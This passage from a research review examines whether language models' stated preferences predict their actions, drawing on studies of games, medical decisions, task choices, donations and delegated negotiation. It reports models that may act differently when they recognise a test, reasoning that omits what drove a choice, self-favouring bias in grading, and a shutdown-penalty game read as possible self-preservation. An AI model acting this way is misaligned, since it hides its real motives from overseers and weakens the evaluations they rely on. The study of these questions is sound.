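The studies furthest from this standard compare two kinds of answer. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) wrote 23 general questions about risk, fairness, morality and other subjects, and paraphrased each one ten times to see how often a model endorsed a principle. They then gave the model concrete cases in which it could follow the principle or not. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it in 50% of the cases, its deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On risk, it was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on about 84% of the general questions, so they left it out.

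Some of these deviations are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it had a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. When swerving would hit two people, it kept the car on course. Someone could reasonably accept one death, but not two, to save five people. Another general question is whether people value looks over money in a partner, which is about human behavior rather than the model's preference.

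Gu and colleagues report a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. They conclude that context changes GPT's internal reasoning more than Gemini's. But they calculate this measure from the same shares of answers, so it adds no information about reasoning. It also depends on the direction of change. A fall from 95% to 55% gives a divergence of 0.69, while a rise from 55% to 95% gives 0.41. GPT's higher figure may only mean that its general answers were more one-sided.

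In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that Gu and colleagues compared two sets of stated preferences, one general and one detailed. Gu and colleagues call the model's choices in concrete cases "revealed" preferences, but the model was not controlling a car and had no reason to think it was.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers models are allowed to give. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in two ways for each of 24 models. One ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and the other from 3,000 dilemmas in which values conflict. When both sets of questions forced a choice, the correlation between the rankings varied widely across models. When models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract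 questions, the correlation rose markedly (from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B). When models could give such answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values. In the abstract questions, this removed weak preferences and kept the strong ones, which better predicted the models' choices in the dilemmas. In the dilemmas, many models gave so many neutral answers that too few choices remained for a reliable ranking. A strong stated preference may therefore indicate which option a model will favor when it has to choose. But an agent can often ask the user or put off the decision, and a forced-choice test can't predict whether it will.

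### From choice tests to games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used choice tests to predict how models play games. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen tests in which the model divides money or trades it against a benefit to the environment. Ten of the tests are established in research on people.

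The models then played three games of up to five rounds each against a scripted partner, and the prompt disclosed the rule the partner followed. In every round, both players receive 10 tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one in total to the two players. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of what they keep if their joint contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that regrows but can collapse. The choices also affect a separate environmental score.

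Abels and colleagues used one utility function for the tests and the games:

U = θm × [(1 − θa) × own payoff + θa × partner's payoff] − θeq × payoff gap + θenv × environmental outcome

They divide the result by 10, the number of tokens per round. The sizes of θm, θeq and θenv add up to 1. The altruism parameter θa is 0 for a player who ignores the partner's payoff and 0.5 for one who values both payoffs equally.

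Suppose each contributed token returns 0.5 to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner, so contributing one in the last round leaves the player 0.5 worse off and the partner 0.8 better off. If only payoffs matter, this changes the bracketed part of the formula by −0.5 × (1 − θa) + 0.8 × θa, or 1.3θa − 0.5, which is positive when θa is above about 0.38. A player with θa = 0.5 should therefore contribute everything, and one with θa = 0 should contribute nothing.

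For all three models, θa was about 0.5 in the choice tests but close to 0 in the games. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the tests. They gave the payoff gap almost no weight in either setting, which agrees with Horton and colleagues' finding that several models prefer a larger total to an equal split.

Abels and colleagues then used the test results to predict choices in the last round, where a player has no future rounds to plan for. In every combination of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The difference was clearest in the public goods game, where Muse and Qwen kept most of their tokens although their test results implied a much more balanced outcome.

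The tests therefore suggested more concern for others than the models showed in play. The tokens had no value in either setting, so this difference doesn't show that the games measure the models' preferences more accurately. A question about dividing money draws attention to the recipient, whereas a game with rules and a running score may look like something to win. An agent that manages a shared budget is in a situation more like the games, so a forecast based on the tests would probably overestimate its generosity.

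#### Allowing for imperfect decisions

A choice in a game depends on planning as well as preferences. If the partner copies the player's previous contribution, then with the returns above, contributing a token costs the player 0.5 now but brings back 0.8 in the next round. Even a completely selfish player should therefore contribute until the last round. Looking only one round ahead would explain a model's failure to do so, but no value of θa between 0 and 1 would.

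Abels and colleagues therefore estimated five features of decision-making along with the preferences. These were how reliably the model chooses the better action, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead (ω), how strongly it tends to repeat or avoid its last action, and how often it chooses at random (ε). The probability of an action is

P = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(full planning) + ω × P(one round ahead)] + ε/11

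where 11 is the number of possible actions. The two probabilities in brackets come from a softmax, as in Buchanan and Foster's estimates, with a precision that multiplies the utilities. In the last-round example with θa = 0.5, a player with a precision of 20 is about 20 times as likely to contribute all ten tokens as none. With a precision of 5, the player is only about twice as likely.

To test these additions, the researchers gave the models 23 personas with known priorities, fitted the formula to three quarters of the scenarios in each game and predicted the rest. The full formula did better than a forecast that assumed the persona's intended priorities and perfect planning. It also did better than versions that estimated only the preferences or only the decision-making, so both parts improved the predictions, at least for new scenarios in the same game.

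Predicting a different game is harder. When the researchers applied the estimates from one game to another without adjusting them, the predictions were usually at least as accurate as the forecast from the persona's instructions. Estimates from the collective-risk game best predicted the other two games. The estimated weights on money and the environment also agreed more closely between games than between the games and the choice tests.

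These transfers are weaker evidence about a model's default preferences because each persona kept the same instructions in every game. The personas ranged from pure self-interest to caring only about the environment, and a model that follows the same instructions in two games will look consistent whatever its defaults are. The comparison forecast was also easy to beat on some measures because it gave almost no probability to any action except the best one. A harder benchmark would predict each model's choices from how other models with the same persona play the same game.

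### Stated beliefs and actions

Wrong assumptions about a model's beliefs can also make a forecast inaccurate. A medical agent that orders many tests may be risk-averse, or it may assign a high probability to the patient being ill. Asking the model for that probability would distinguish the two explanations, but only if the model acts on the probability it gives.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions in cases of heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate one, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

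If the stated probability of illness reflects all the information the model has about a patient's condition, knowing whether the model diagnosed the patient should not help predict illness any better. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill and diagnoses 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 are ill, but only 10 of the other 60, the stated probability is right on average, but the diagnoses reflect information that it left out.

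All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a higher stated probability moved the model toward actions that suit an ill patient. It clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and the only clear violation was by Llama in the fever cases.

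This method requires no assumption about how a model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, so it can be used to check beliefs before estimating preferences. Such a check is relevant to the study by Sun and colleagues, who inferred risk attitudes by comparing a model's danger ratings with its actions. If the ratings omit some of the beliefs the model acts on, the measured risk attitude partly reflects those beliefs.

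Several of the same researchers compared stated and revealed preferences in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). According to Wang and colleagues, the study found only moderate internal coherence.

### Choices the model must carry out

Wang and colleagues gave 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three kinds of choices between tasks. Each model had to do the task it picked.

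In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 or 40 words. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting or converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models were usually more likely to pick the short version of the tedious ones. This difference increased with capability, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and a statistically insignificant 0.58 among the nine that don't.

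Wang and colleagues call this an aversion to tedium. Another explanation is that only the tedious tasks have checkable answers, unlike the creative ones. A tendency to avoid mistakes would lead a model to sort fewer words but not to write fewer metaphors. Testing a tedious task that is nearly impossible to get wrong, such as writing the same word repeatedly, would help separate the two explanations.

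In another experiment, the model chose which of two questions to answer. According to the fitted scores, if two questions were otherwise similar, a model would choose the one whose asker would probably not welcome an honest reply only about one time in seven. In the third experiment, the model chose between professional tasks from different industries and started work, not knowing that the experimenters would stop it after 300 tokens. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work and to avoid real estate.

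These experiments measure consequential choices but mostly don't try to predict them from an earlier test. In one part that comes close, the experimenters first let the models write about anything they liked, and another model labeled 84% of the 400 essays contemplative. They then had a language model write questions that would produce similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every category of questions from real users, so what models wrote freely predicted what they later chose. But the models also preferred well-written questions in general, and the real users' questions were probably less polished. Having a language model rewrite those questions first would make the comparison fairer.

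None of the choices involved risk, delay or fairness, but the design could be adapted. Researchers could let a model choose either to sort 40 words or to flip a coin that determines whether it sorts 10 or 70, then have it do the sorting. If models that are risk-averse with hypothetical money also avoided the coin flip, their measured risk premium would have predicted a choice with real consequences. The test would work only for models already shown to prefer shorter lists.

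#### Stakes specific to AI systems

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, looked for trade-offs involving things that might matter to an AI. According to Wang and colleagues, the model plays a game for points, but earning the maximum brings a penalty such as being shut down. A model that accepts fewer points would seem to prefer avoiding the penalty.

Wang and colleagues classify these answers as stated preferences, and the shutdown is part of an artificial game. Avoiding it may also be ordinary strategy, as players in many games avoid moves that end the game. The later risk profiles in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* have a similar limitation, because nobody delivered the promised computing power.

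#### Preferences as incentives

If measured preferences guide a model's behavior, offering it a preferred outcome as a reward might improve its performance. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with the models whose fitted preferences had correctly predicted 94% of new choices. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, incentives based on those preferences had no reliable effect on performance.

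A measured preference can therefore predict a model's answers to similar questions without predicting its effort. The preference may still be real, because the model might not believe the promise or might already be doing its best, in which case an incentive could not increase its effort.

### Trying harder for a preferred recipient

Persistence is easier to observe than quality of work, because the experimenter can count a model's attempts before it gives up. Wang and colleagues cite *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) for the concern that models may put less effort into tasks they don't prefer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in an agentic task.

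In one experiment, a user asks the model to send a small amount of bitcoin to a named recipient, such as a charity, a company or a political party. The model has a tool for sending money, but the tool returns an error every time. In separate conversations, the model rates from 0 to 100 how much it would like each recipient to get a donation. The correlation between these ratings and the average number of times the model tried to send the money was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

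Of the studies of models' own preferences, this one comes closest to the standard. It uses a stated preference to predict a different kind of behavior, in a setting where the model appears to be moving real money. The correlations are moderate, though. Squaring them shows that the ratings account for 38% of the variation between recipients for Claude, 25% for GPT-5.5 and 18% for Gemini. Each model had only about 15 recipients, so the weakest correlation could be due to chance, although the fact that all three are positive makes that somewhat less likely.

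Betley and colleagues also let the models choose the recipient. Claude and Gemini tried more often when they chose than they did for any assigned recipient, including the ones they tended to choose. For GPT-5.5, free choice ranked ninth out of 15. The act of choosing may make some models more persistent. If so, ratings of recipients would leave out part of what affects how hard an agent tries when it sets its own goals.

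The researchers removed refusals from the analysis. All the models refused to send money to a charity linked to Hamas, and GPT-5.5 refused nearly every transfer to an American political campaign. Fully predicting an agent's behavior would first require predicting whether it will attempt the task. A rule against political donations could make a model refuse regardless of how it rates the party.

### Agents acting for a person

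Most agents are supposed to follow the preferences of the person they represent rather than their own. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways of communicating those preferences. In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They later answered 13 new questions themselves. Part of their pay could depend on the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

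| What Claude Opus 4.5 received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| A description that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

The top row shows the forecast made without the test. Using the earlier choices raised accuracy by 9 percentage points over this baseline, or slightly more than one extra correct answer in 13. Using the written instructions added slightly less than one correct answer in 13. A standard economic formula with constant relative risk aversion, fitted to the same 13 choices, was 75% accurate, statistically indistinguishable from Claude's 74%. Two well-chosen examples were enough to match the accuracy achieved with the written instructions.

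People's instructions seem to have been less useful because they left out too much. People wrote 239 characters on average, compared with 1,546 for Claude's descriptions, and they wrote more about the highest prize and less about expected value. But a longer description by a language model isn't always better. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, predictions based on its own descriptions were correct 71% of the time, no better than those based on people's instructions.

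The advantage of examples was largest for people whose choices violate expected utility theory. For instance, someone might prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the theory requires the same preference in both. Each such reversal, out of a possible four, lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points when it had instructions and by 2.6 when it had examples. People may find it hard to put such a pattern into words even though their choices show it.

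The participants were poor judges of which method suited them. The examples worked better for 46% and the instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. Of the participants for whom one method worked better, 56% chose it, which is not significantly more than chance.

Agents with the same information about a person could also take different risks for her, depending on the model. In some questions, the person's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries. When given both, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time.

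#### Delegated negotiation

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied people who let AI agents negotiate for them. According to Ellis and Huang, the study found that people differ considerably in how well they can state their preferences, and that these differences carry through to economic outcomes. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also cites the study as finding that outcomes varied substantially from person to person. A forecast based only on a model's default preferences would miss this variation, which could come from differences in what people want or in how well they express it.

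*When LLM Agents Negotiate* proposes judging negotiating agents by whether they advance the interests of the people they represent, rather than by whether they bargain as humans do. It compares the agents with the theoretical equilibrium of a bargaining problem in which one side has private information. The comparison can show whether an agent creates value, transfers it to the other side, or destroys it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal. Without such a benchmark, and without knowing the client's goals, an experimenter can't tell whether an agent that gives up money, as many of Araujo and Uhlig's proposers did, is failing a selfish client or doing what a generous client wants.

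### Why a forecast fails

A measured preference may fail to predict behavior because it was weak. Preference strength made a large difference when Ellis and Huang used Claude to predict people's choices from their past ones. Claude predicted 99% of choices correctly when one lottery was clearly better, but only about 70% of the others. Among language models, Wang and colleagues found that more capable ones had stronger preferences between questions. But six of the 20 models had a position bias strong enough to decide at least 76% of otherwise even choices. Reversing the order of the options, as Buchanan and Foster did, identifies the weak preferences, and forecasts should fail mainly on those.

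The demands of the task can also hide a strong preference. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 leisure activities, then asked them in new conversations to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. Some versions of the task gave the model a tool that returns the exact time or flips a coin. The table shows the correlation between a model's rating of an activity and how often it picked that activity:

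| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

Without a tool, the ratings predicted the supposedly random picks quite well. With the clock, some models looked at the time before deciding which digits would stand for which activity, so they could still pick the one they had rated higher. A coin flip gave them almost no opportunity to do this, and the correlation nearly vanished. The ratings were the same throughout, so a low correlation in the last column doesn't mean the model has no preference.

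These picks may not reflect the models' own tastes. The models' ratings of how good each activity would be for the user predicted the picks almost as well as their measured preferences did, and slightly better for Claude Opus 4.8 without a tool. Separating the two explanations would require activities that a model prefers but considers bad for the user, or the reverse.

Instructions can override a preference, but not always fully. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, coding agents picked the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labeled with the names of different models. The agents favored answers attributed to more capable models and, in some cases, to their own developer's models. Telling the agents to load only the data appropriate for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and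 answers, which hid the labels, removed it in both.

A statement of priorities is less reliable than such a specific rule. Abels and colleagues' purely environmental persona should have had an environmental weight of 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values in its system prompt, its choices in the dilemmas rarely fit the ranking better and often fit it worse. An experimenter has to run the same task with and without the instructions to separate their effect from the model's default behavior.

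Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that recent models often recognize tests, but they consider this less of a problem for their own experiments because the models had to do the work they chose whether or not they suspected a test, and it was not obvious which choice an examiner would approve of. That defense is reasonable for a choice between sorting fewer words and sorting more. It is weaker for the dictator game, where an examiner would obviously approve of a fair split, and a model that splits money fairly in the test might not do so at work.

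An experimenter could compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, but the reasoning may leave out a suspicion of being tested. In the experiment with leisure activities, the models' reasoning rarely mentioned that a preference had influenced the choice. A better check would be to hide the trade-off in routine work and see whether the choice test still predicts what the model does.
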